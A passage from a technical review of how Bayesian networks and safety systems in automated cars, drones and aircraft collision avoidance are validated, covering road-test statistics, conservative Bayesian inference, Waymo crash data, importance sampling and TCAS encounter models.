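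Bazzano and colleagues used data from people to predict whether a drone-control system should warn the operator, suggest an action or act alone. Their network chose correctly in 83.44% of cases in cross-validation. That average doesn't show which errors were dangerous. Acting alone when the operator should have decided could be much worse than giving an unnecessary warning.

For rare equipment failures, designers usually have to rely on expert knowledge and staged faults. Li and colleagues simulated a car that lost its satellite signal from the 20th to the 60th second of a 100-second drive, and their network's risk estimate rose as intended. Schumann and colleagues built a network that monitors aircraft software and tested it on a fault they had designed. A nearly full file system delayed control messages, which can make an aircraft oscillate as if the pilot were overcorrecting. The network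 could help to distinguish this software fault from pilot error. Both tests check that a monitor responds to a failure its designers had in mind. Schumann and colleagues list unexpected and unmodelled failures, where monitoring matters most, as an open question.

Ulbrich and Maurer's Audi used a monitor of this kind on public roads. Part of its network tracked the sensors' current range and whether all necessary software was running, and it could rule out a lane change if these were inadequate. The road drives tested this monitor together with the rest of the system, so they cannot show how many real sensor failures it would have caught.

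### Recognising a manoeuvre and controlling a car

The Daimler results are the best measurements here of how well a Bayesian network recognises lane changes in real traffic. In the test drives, the system displayed the recognised manoeuvres to the people in the car. Passing the probabilities to the adaptive cruise control was still a concept in Wang's thesis, so the results do not directly measure how safely a car would drive with the network.

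If a car recognises a cut-in 1.1 seconds before the other vehicle's bumper crosses the lane marking and immediately brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it has slowed by 2.2 m/s at the moment of crossing but gained only 1.2 metres of extra distance. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would gain 4.8 metres, but then each false alarm could endanger the driver behind. Whether early recognition prevents collisions depends on the brakes, the following distance, the decision rule and the other driver's response. Testing recognition on recordings does not account for any of these.

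The networks of Ulbrich and Maurer and of Noh and An did influence how cars moved in real traffic, but both teams mainly report how the complete system behaved. No system in the table has both a measured error rate for its network and a measured safety record for the car that used it.

| Model | Role of the network | Setting | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATmobile, 1995 | Chooses driving actions | Closed-loop simulation | Various difficult situations | Taxi coped with them |
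| Schubert's network | Recommends lane changes | Recorded motorway driving | Selected sequences | Traces of expected utility |
| Audi lane-change network, 2015 | Assesses whether a change is possible and useful | Closed-loop simulation and public roads | About 60,000 km | Worked in traffic; no error rate |
| Highway framework | Rates threats for a rule-based planner | Closed track and public highways | Staged scenarios and highway drives | Judged sufficiently reliable |
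| Intersection framework | Rates threats at intersections | Closed urban road | Staged vehicles, some breaking the rules | Judged sufficiently reliable |
| Daimler original network with extra evidence, 2016 | Recognises manoeuvres | Recorded motorway traffic | 236 lane changes, 100 lane-keeping sequences | 97.9% recall, 97.1% precision |
| Daimler dynamic network, 2016 | Recognises manoeuvres | Recorded motorway traffic | The same sequences | 95.8% recall, 92.2% precision |
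| Daimler dynamic network, 2018 | Recognises manoeuvres | Recorded motorway traffic | 350 sequences, half of them lane changes | 98.9% of lane changes, 100% of lane-keeping |
| BATmobile driver models | Predict other drivers' actions | Simulator data | Vehicles driven by a decision tree | Learned simulated behaviour |
| Attack detector, 2017 | Identifies the source of a fault | Physical robot | 70 data sets for learning, 30 for testing | Separates cyber from physical attacks |
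| Autonomy-level network, 2017 | Sets how much a drone system does alone | Experiments with people | Cross-validation on participants' data | 83.44% correct |

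## What road operation can establish

None of the networks tested on roads came with a measured safety record for the car that used it. Serious crashes are rare, so such a record requires a great many miles of driving. A fleet with no serious crashes may not have driven far enough to have one.

### How far is far enough?

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatality, and r is the probability of a fatality in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of this clean record is

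(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

The usual convention is to rule out any value of r that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For a perfect score on 236 lane changes, this gives the earlier limit of about 1.3%.

American traffic had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, 275 million miles of driving would bring three deaths on average, and none about 5% of the time. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, therefore treats 275 million miles without a fatality as evidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse than human drivers, but not that it is better. If one fatality occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

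Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much more driving. If the fleet is 20% safer, about 5 billion miles are needed by the RAND calculation. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatalities and the fleet about 43, a difference only slightly larger than chance would often produce. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances, so test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

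The 3/n limit depends on four premises, and each can fail in practice.

The limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n failure-free miles assumes that the miles are independent. Failures can come in clusters, for example if a fault affects every car that passes a new junction until engineers correct it. If clusters averaged ten failures, the 3/n limit would apply to the rate of clusters, and the limit on the failure rate would be 30/n. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the independence assumption and allow each test result to depend on the previous one.

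The system must also stay the same. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crash reports from the robotaxi company Waymo between June 2025 and April 2026, involving three software versions. If one version drove a third of a fleet's miles, the limit based on that version's record alone is three times as high.

The roads used for testing must be representative of those where the cars will drive. According to Waymo, human drivers are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars drive, but 1.95 in Phoenix. A clean record in Phoenix would therefore be weak evidence about safety in San Francisco.

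Finally, the fleet must record events correctly. If it logged only half of them, the probability of a log with no events would be e^(−rn/2), and the limit would be 6/n. Few fatalities go unrecorded, but minor collisions and near misses often do.

### Using what is known before the road test

Bayesian inference can include evidence that the 3/n limit leaves out, such as design reviews, simulation and proofs about the software. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible accident rate, and updates it with the miles driven. But when there are few or no accidents, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of it.

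Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that they can defend. The calculation then finds which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the least confidence in the safety claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to automated cars. In its main example, the developer aims for a fatality rate 100 times lower than the human rate, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car has achieved this. The assessor needs to establish with 95% confidence only that the car is no worse than human drivers.

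1. The assessor has to place 90% of the probability on rates that meet the developer's goal. The least favourable choice is to put all of it exactly at the goal, 1.09 in 10 billion, because that is where a clean record is least likely.
2. The other 10% goes just above the human rate of 1.09 in 100 million. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, this one produces clean records most often.
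3. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1. After n clean miles, they are 9 × e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two rates, or 1.079 in 100 million.
4. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19/9) / d, which is 69 million miles.

If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the goal, the same calculation gives 476 million miles. At 50% it gives about 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure. The strong prior belief therefore replaces some 200 million miles of driving, and the assessor needs good grounds for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest fitting a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They say that justifying strong enough beliefs about a whole car is an unsolved problem. No number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the developer's goal, because the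 assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

A fatality changes the least favourable prior, which now places the 90% at the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, since a fatality would be least expected there. Zhao and colleagues set this minimum at 1 in 10^15 miles, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. The car would then need to drive about 1.56 billion miles with no more than that one fatality to support the original claim. If the minimum were 1 in 10^12, it would need about 0.92 billion. Before the fatality, the choice of minimum made no difference to the required mileage.

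### New software, new cities and larger fleets

Developers keep changing their cars. One argument for treating the accident rate as constant anyway is that a simple safety system may prevent most accidents and stay the same while the learned software changes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, regard this as a first approximation. For larger changes, they add a second belief, which is how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles from the example. To make the same claim about the new version, it must drive these additional miles without a fatality:

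| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the developer's goal but has only a comparison with the old version for judging the new one. An extremely long clean record for the old version can even increase the miles that the new one needs, because the old version may have been extremely safe while the new one is not.

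These calculations are still needed when safety drivers are taking over from test cars less and less often. Takeovers are far more common than crashes, and their rate usually falls as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues fitted several models to 528 takeovers over 51 months of Waymo's testing, and estimated that the next would probably come after 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly or overlook a danger, and if the latest update has made the car worse, the trend will not show it until the next failure.

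Another approach is to limit how many people are at risk while there is little evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues. At each stage of deployment, the assessor calculates a conservative probability that the fleet will operate without failure for a limited further distance.

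For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no fault that could cause a fatality, and has no firm belief about how dangerous the car is if it does have one. Before any driving, the probability of completing the first stage without a fatality is at least 90%. Once the fleet has driven some distance without a fatality, the probability that it will do so again over the same distance is at least 97.4%, however long the distance is. The probability is at least 99.6% for a further tenth of that distance and at least 92.7% for ten times that distance. The operator can therefore expand in stages sized to the distance already driven without a fatality, but each calculation applies only while the car and the roads it uses stay the same.

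### Miles on easy and hard roads

The methods described so far treat every mile alike. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that this can make a car look safer than it is. He divides driving into five operating conditions, each with its own accident rate, and treats both the rates and the share of driving in each condition as uncertain. His example uses accident rates far higher than those of real cars to make the effect visible. In it, a fleet drives 500 miles without an accident, many of them in the most dangerous condition.

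| Condition | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before | After | Expected share of driving, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 10% | 23% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 10% | 13% |
| All driving | 2.3 | 2.5 | | |

After 500 miles, the expected accident rate falls in every condition but rises overall, because the fleet drove more in dangerous conditions than expected. A black-box calculation, which uses only total miles and accidents, gives a more optimistic result after those miles than before them. Popov also found that black-box predictions from conservative Bayesian inference could be more optimistic than his own.

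The rise depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. If engineers had deliberately sent the cars to difficult roads, the original shares would still be the best forecast, and the expected rate would fall to about 2.0 accidents per 1,000 miles. A fleet log should therefore record why the cars drove where they did, as well as the conditions. Even a large fleet may drive few miles in some combinations of conditions, just as some rows of a probability table have hardly any cases. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates the reliability of a single machine-learning component separately for each type of situation.

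### A monitor that allows or intervenes

Evidence accumulates much faster from a component that makes a decision in every planning cycle than from a count of fatalities. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that checks each movement the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. A false alarm is an intervention against a safe movement, and a miss is an unsafe movement that the monitor allows. Each decision counts as one trial, and the assessor uses only decisions made in similar conditions, such as dry daytime driving at urban traffic lights with one software version.

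To determine which decisions were correct, Salako and Muhammad recommend fixing a rule in advance that does not depend on the monitor's own score. For instance, an intervention is correct if the proposed movement would have broken a stated safety condition. When the monitor allows a movement and nothing later interferes with it, the car's recordings show whether the condition held. In their illustrative log, the monitor allows a car to continue at 14.5 m/s when it is 20.9 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 m/s. The recording shows that the monitor should have intervened, so the decision is a miss.

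Interventions are harder to label. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. The assessor has to use the data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In an earlier study of Waymo's test drives, Schwall and colleagues did this by simulating the path the car would have taken and how other road users might have responded. Every false alarm is an intervention, so the number of false alarms always depends on such reconstructions, while most misses are visible in the recordings. If the simulation makes other drivers too good at avoiding collisions, the assessor will count justified interventions as false alarms. The paper's calculations treat all labels as correct.

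Salako and Muhammad give the example of a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses, or one failure in 12,500 decisions. Many real logs would record the four failures but not their types. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to examine whether the missing detail matters.

The assessor wants to show that the total probability of failure, counting both false alarms and misses, is below some limit. They start with a stated confidence that the monitor meets a stricter target. They also believe that no monitor is perfect, meaning either that the total failure probability has some minimum above zero or, more strongly, that each type of failure has its own minimum above zero. The logs may or may not record the type of each failure, so there are four cases, and the paper has a theorem for each.

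All four theorems have the same form:

lowest confidence = a × L2 / (a × L2 + (1 − a) × L1)

Here, a is the prior confidence that the monitor meets the target. L2 is the lowest probability of the recorded results for any monitor that meets the target, and L1 is the highest probability of those results for any monitor that exceeds the limit.

For a small constructed example, suppose the log has 50,000 decisions and only one failure, a false alarm. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails at most once in 10,000 decisions, and wants to claim that it fails at most twice in 10,000. The minimum is 1 in 10 million for each type, or 2 in 10 million in total. The theorems then guarantee these levels of confidence in the claim:

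| What the assessor believes | Log omits the type of failure | Log records a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The total failure probability has a minimum | 99.5% | 0% |
| Each type of failure has a minimum | 99.5% | 40% |

The last column would be the same if the failure had been a miss. So the assessor who does not know the type of failure is 99.5% confident, even though learning either type would reduce the guaranteed confidence to 40% or less.

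This is because the least favourable prior differs between the two failure types. After a false alarm, it is one in which good monitors almost never raise false alarms, so the logged false alarm suggests that this monitor is not good. After a miss, it is one in which good monitors almost never miss. But no single prior can make both types nearly impossible for good monitors while keeping the total failure probability realistic. When the log omits the type, a prior in which good monitors almost never raise false alarms can still explain the failure as a miss. The 99.5% is the lowest value for an unlabelled failure, but it is not a safe estimate for the failure that occurred.

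If there have been no failures, there are no failure types to distinguish, and all four theorems give the same result. After a failure, their results can differ greatly. In the paper's example, a monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. If the log records the failure's type and the assessor has stated a minimum for each type, the monitor needs about 10 trillion further decisions without a failure to restore 95% confidence. Omitting the type from the log reduces this number by a factor of about 1,000. If the log records the type but the assessor has stated only a total minimum, no amount of further operation can restore that confidence.

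When logs do not record whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the guaranteed confidence for every possible division of the failures between the two types and using the lowest result. Two unlabelled failures can be divided in three ways. Salako and Muhammad answer Popov's criticism similarly, arguing that conservative Bayesian inference guarantees a cautious result only for the data and model it uses, so it would have been conservative in his example if it had included the operating conditions.

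The results of 0% and 40% show how little one can prove about the monitor from such limited beliefs, not that the monitor is bad. They can improve if the assessor finds evidence about how often comparable monitors raise false alarms and miss dangers. The total failure probability is also a poor measure of safety by itself. If only 1 in 100,000 decisions requires an intervention, a monitor that always allows everything will fail only that often and easily meet the target in the constructed example. The paper notes that its methods can be extended to the share of dangers caught, which would be zero for such a monitor.

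Salako and Muhammad also test the premise that decisions are independent. If the assessor doubts this at all, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the monitor is good, or that the car has been in easy conditions for a long time.

### What fleet records now show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The other rows cover specific types of injury crashes.

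| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Sideways injury crash between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
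| Front-to-rear injury crash between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These data are sufficient for serious injuries. With three such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying number extends to 8.8, less than a sixth of 58. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind, a risk for any car that slows needlessly.

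The data are not sufficient to assess fatalities alone. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three fatalities in 271.3 million miles, so even driving that far without a fatality would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. For this reason, Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes and counts them with serious injuries. The miles that once seemed to require decades of test driving came mostly from a commercial service, so they are strong evidence about cars already in use but could not have informed the decision to release those cars.

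An independent study found smaller reductions on a broader measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The institute removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

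Many human drivers do not report crashes they should, so the standard IIHS applied to Waymo was probably stricter than the one behind the human figures. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This method can include every company, but it cannot show whether any company has cars that crash less often than human drivers.

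### Objections to the human baseline

Dividing crashes by miles is not enough to make a comparison fair. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the result also depends on how researchers construct the human benchmark and whether the places and driving conditions match.

One objection to comparing a fleet with the average human driver is that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A fleet can be safer than that average and still more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Comparing a fleet with newer cars, which have better safety equipment, is easier. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the whole human-driven fleet and 90% fewer than cars from the 2018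 to 2021 model years, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. The estimate is national and may be wrong for particular cities. But without any correction, the expected number of human injury crashes would still be about 696, and Waymo's 183 would be 74% fewer. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, but it leaves a crash out of that category until it has the police report, which could make its own count too low.

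The benchmark adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, but not for the time of day. It excludes motorways, and none of the cities has much snow, so the results do not apply to driving on motorways or in snow. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. This cannot explain most of the difference in injury crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much.

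The totals also combine many software versions, which is a harder problem. They give a good estimate of the service's effect so far, but the current version may be better or worse than average. Waymo uses a separate approval process before release, not these totals, to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

### From the vehicle to the network inside it

Waymo's safety results do not describe the models inside its software, so they are not evidence for or against Bayesian networks. Even if a fleet used a Bayesian network, a good crash record would not show that its probabilities were right, because the rest of the car and other drivers can make up for the network's mistakes.

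Suppose a fleet used the cut-in network, which misses about one cut-in every 25 hours, or every 750 miles at 30 miles per hour. If one missed cut-in in 100,000 led to an injury crash, the fleet would have about 3.6 such crashes in 271.3 million miles. A faulty network that missed twice as many cut-ins would lead to about 7.2. Chance could hide this difference, since a fleet with the faulty network would have four or fewer crashes about 16% of the time. Engineers could detect the fault much sooner from a log of the network's decisions, which after 30,000 miles would contain about 80 missed cut-ins instead of 40.

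The log must include the probability the network gave, the action the car took and what the other vehicle did next. Cases where the car slowed are as hard to label as the monitor's interventions. To measure the network's effect on driving, an operator could randomly assign cars to two software versions that differ only in the network, then compare how often each group brakes hard or comes too close to other vehicles. Both groups would need to drive on similar roads at similar times. Without such a comparison, a fall in crashes after an update could be due to the network, another software change or easier traffic.

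## What simulation can establish

A simulator can test two versions of a network in exactly the same traffic, which is impossible on real roads. An engineer can save the random numbers used in a simulated encounter and run it again with one change. For example, the car can hold its speed in one run and slow down in the other, while the neighbouring driver starts from the same place with the same plans. A traffic recording contains only one of these outcomes. The simulator also stores the other driver's intention, so a tester can compare the network's estimate with that intention as well as with the manoeuvre that followed. Testers can also repeat a crash a thousand times without injuring anyone.

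These advantages apply only to the simulated world. If the car slows and the simulated driver moves into the gap, that driver is following a rule that somebody wrote or an algorithm learned. If the rule is wrong, the comparison between slowing and holding speed is wrong too, even if the engineer can repeat it exactly.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Simulating ordinary traffic is a slow way to count crashes, because nearly every run ends without one. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that estimating a failure probability of one in a billion reliably would take billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces that number. The simulator generates dangerous encounters much more often than they really happen, and the calculation gives each one a smaller weight to compensate:

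estimated failure rate = (1 / N) × sum of [f(x) × p(x) / q(x)]

Here N is the number of simulated encounters, x is one of them, and f(x) is 1 if x ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Encounter x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulator.

In the cut-in network, 400 of every 100,000 encounters are cut-ins without drift or an indicator. Suppose 10 of those 400 leave such a short gap that the car crashes in 20% of simulated runs, and the car never crashes in any other encounter. The true rate is then 2 crashes per 100,000 encounters. An engineer who simulated 100,000 encounters sampled directly from the network would see no crashes about 14% of the time. With importance sampling, the engineer can simulate just 1,000 encounters and make half of them short-gap cut-ins.

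| Type of encounter | Share on the road | Share in simulation | Weight | Expected crashes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-gap cut-in without warning | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 100 |
| All others | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |

The 100 crashes have a total weight of 0.02. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need more than five million runs to be as precise.

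This precision depends on the assumption that the car never crashes in the other encounters, and 500 runs are too few to confirm it. Even with no crashes in those runs, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate in those encounters is 0.6%, 300 times the estimated overall rate. A single crash among them would multiply the estimate by about 100. The engineer therefore needs many runs, or a good argument, for every type of encounter in which the car might fail. The calculation omits failures in any type of encounter that the simulator never generates. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which helps choose q by adjusting it over several rounds of simulation.

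The weights also require p(x), which describes how often the car meets each type of encounter. The simulator cannot supply p(x), so it has to come from observations of traffic. If short-gap cut-ins make up 3 encounters in 10,000 instead of the assumed 1, the true rate is 6 crashes in 100,000, but the simulation would estimate 2 in 100,000. More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

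### When the simulator shares the network's assumptions

An exposure model also has to reproduce how often different signs occur together. Suppose a programmer generates simulated traffic from the cut-in network's own tables, drawing drift and indicator independently. About 96% of the simulated vehicles that show both signs will cut in, as the network predicts. On the road with the missing arrow, described earlier, about 72% of vehicles showing both signs cut in.

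More runs make this result look more convincing without making it more accurate. After 40,000 encounters, about 1,000 vehicles will have shown both signs, and the 95% confidence interval will extend 1.2 percentage points either side of 96.2%. After four million encounters, it will extend 0.12 points either side, but the true figure is far outside both intervals.

Such a test can still find some errors. If a programmer swapped the two indicator probabilities in the network's code, the network would give vehicles with both signs a 2.7% probability of cutting in, and the mismatch with the simulated traffic would show immediately. However, the test would miss the mistake if the simulator read its probabilities from the same faulty file. A closed-loop simulation can also reveal timing faults, such as a correct warning that comes too late for the brakes to help, or a car that repeatedly slows and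 speeds up as the posterior crosses back and forth over the 20% threshold.

The programmer can also change the simulated traffic to see which assumptions matter. Adding the dependency between drift and indicator would make needless hard braking ten times as common. The team would then need to look for the dependency in data from real roads, because the simulation can't show whether it exists there.

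A team can avoid circular validation by fitting the simulated traffic to observations that it did not use to build the network, then checking the fitted simulation against further observations. Aviation researchers have done something similar on a national scale.

### Encounter models learned from radar

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. TCAS uses a large set of rules and assumes that aircraft will continue in a straight line. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the expected penalty for each possible instruction in a table. A program calculates the table by working backwards from possible collisions, using a model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot's response time varies. In flight, ACAS X also allows for uncertainty about where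 the aircraft are.

The Bayesian networks generate the simulated traffic used to test the two systems, neither of which is itself a Bayesian network. Simulation is essential because real mid-air collisions are rare. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours.

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one of these traffic models, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory from nine months of data from more than 120 radars across the United States. The data covered about 24 million flight hours. After the team filtered out formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and some other cases, 411,867 close encounters remained. In each one, at least one of the two aircraft was probably in contact with air traffic control. The laboratory also used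 data from more than 200 radars to build a model for aircraft that may not be in contact with controllers.

The first model has 16 variables. Two describe the altitude and class of airspace, and two give the category of each aircraft. Eight describe the aircraft's speeds, accelerations, turn rates and vertical rates. The last four describe their positions relative to each other at the closest approach. The researchers used a search algorithm to find a high-scoring structure in which no node had more than five parents. They also restricted the direction of the arrows so that, for example, the airspace could influence the type of aircraft but not the reverse. They filled the probability tables using the radar counts, adding one imaginary case for each state.

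The simulator creates and tests an encounter in four steps:

1. It draws the airspace, the aircraft, their initial motion and their positions at the closest approach from one Bayesian network.
2. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network to update their turns, climbs and descents every second, usually for 50 seconds.
3. It places the aircraft so that they would reach those positions if neither took avoiding action.
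4. It runs the encounter without a collision avoidance system, then repeats it with one.

Kochenderfer and colleagues checked the model using features that it did not represent directly, so the check, unlike a circular test, could reveal a mismatch. The aircraft crossed each other's altitude in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones, which is reasonably close. They approached each other very slowly in 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the generated ones. The researchers considered both results realistic, but the generated rate of slow approaches is about 65% too high, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference in a sample this large. TCAS works less well in slow approaches, so this error probably makes it look slightly worse than it is.

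The data may also not show what would have happened without TCAS, because some of the recorded pilots may have been following its instructions. The researchers could not identify these cases, but expected them to have little effect.

### The same software in two airspaces

Testers usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it, so a lower ratio is better.

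*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) compared two versions of TCAS using 500,000 encounters from the US model. Only about 0.3% of encounters in the model would be near collisions without TCAS, so ordinary sampling would have been expected to produce about 1,500. If both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots followed its instructions, the expected number fell to about 24, and the upgrade would have prevented less than one of those. The study therefore used importance sampling to sample close encounters more often, and ran both versions on the same set.

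The table compares their results with earlier ones from a European traffic model. The European figures for the upgrade include only one of its two changes.

| Other aircraft | US model, old version | US model, upgrade | European model, old version | European model, upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS and the pilot responds | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Has TCAS but the pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
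| Does not have TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% | 22.1% |

In the US model, the upgrade lowers the risk ratio in all three cases. In the European model, it lowers the ratio when the other pilot ignores TCAS or the other aircraft does not have it, but raises it slightly when both pilots respond, by too little to show in the rounded figures. The US ratio falls slightly in that last case, which Espindle and colleagues attribute mainly to the change that the European figures leave out.

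When one pilot ignores TCAS, the old version's risk ratio is more than twice as high in the European model as in the US model. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the aircraft move. In the US model, 60–75% of aircraft fly level during an encounter, compared with 35–55% in the European model, and the path of a climbing or descending aircraft is harder for TCAS to predict.

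The US model has lower risk ratios than the European model but about seven times as many encounters per flight hour. It therefore implies about three times as many near collisions per flight hour when one pilot ignores TCAS.

Espindle and colleagues also compared the US model with 10,702 flight paths from encounters in which TCAS had issued an instruction. Below 18,000 feet, 60–70% of these aircraft were flying level, similar to the proportion in the model. The recordings came from busy areas around airports, so they are weaker evidence about aircraft at cruising altitude.

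### Pilots who do not follow the instructions

Simulations of TCAS often assume that every pilot responds, or that pilots are equally likely to respond in every encounter. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss tested the second assumption with 80,955 recorded encounters. Pilots followed 56% of the instructions to climb or descend, but only 29% of those that required them to reverse their current climb or descent.

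Londner and Moss used a Bayesian network to identify the conditions that affected pilots' responses, then added the results to a simulation of about four million encounters. They compared this with a simulation that gave every pilot the same 66% chance of responding, the average across those encounters. The risk ratio was higher when the chance of responding varied, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did. The average chance was the same in both simulations, but when it varied, pilots were less likely to respond in some of the encounters where a response would have helped most.

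This is the aviation equivalent of the missing arrow, although the 21% may be too high. Some of the recorded pilots who ignored TCAS could probably see the other aircraft and knew they were safe. The simulation applied the low response rates from those recordings to head-on encounters in which only a response to TCAS could prevent a near collision.

Other simulations look for failures without trying to measure how often they occur. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a test with about 8.4 million encounters, in which the aircraft manoeuvred at the worst possible moments for TCAS. Some of the manoeuvres went slightly beyond what is typical in US airspace. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to search for the most likely failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the search started with encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model.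 The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by noisy measurements. Engineers can use the failures these simulations find to fix a system, but they need an exposure model to estimate its failure rate.

### Flight tests and monitoring

The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months testing it in simulation, adjusting it and testing it again. A system tuned like this may depend on errors in the simulator, so its developers also need evidence from outside the simulator. As one set of flight tests began, Aerospace America reported that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, had already handled millions of simulated encounters and 180,000 encounters recorded by radar, and that its developers expected no problems.

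According to Katz and colleagues, two major flight tests with 279 scripted encounters revealed several performance problems. The developers also used the data to update and validate their simulators. These flights could not have measured the risk of a near collision. Even if the encounters had been representative, 279 without a near collision would only have shown that the rate was probably below about 1.1%, and the US model gives a rate of 0.3% even without TCAS. Airline pilots then used ACAS Xa on ordinary flights for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and in how it tracked other aircraft.

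Monitoring continues once a system is in service. TCAS transmits a report of each instruction, and ground radars record it along with the aircraft's movements. Olszta and Olson (2011) studied 36,689 of these events in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*. About three quarters probably resulted from normal, safe procedures that keep aircraft 500 or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The developers of ACAS X used such findings to reduce unwanted alerts.

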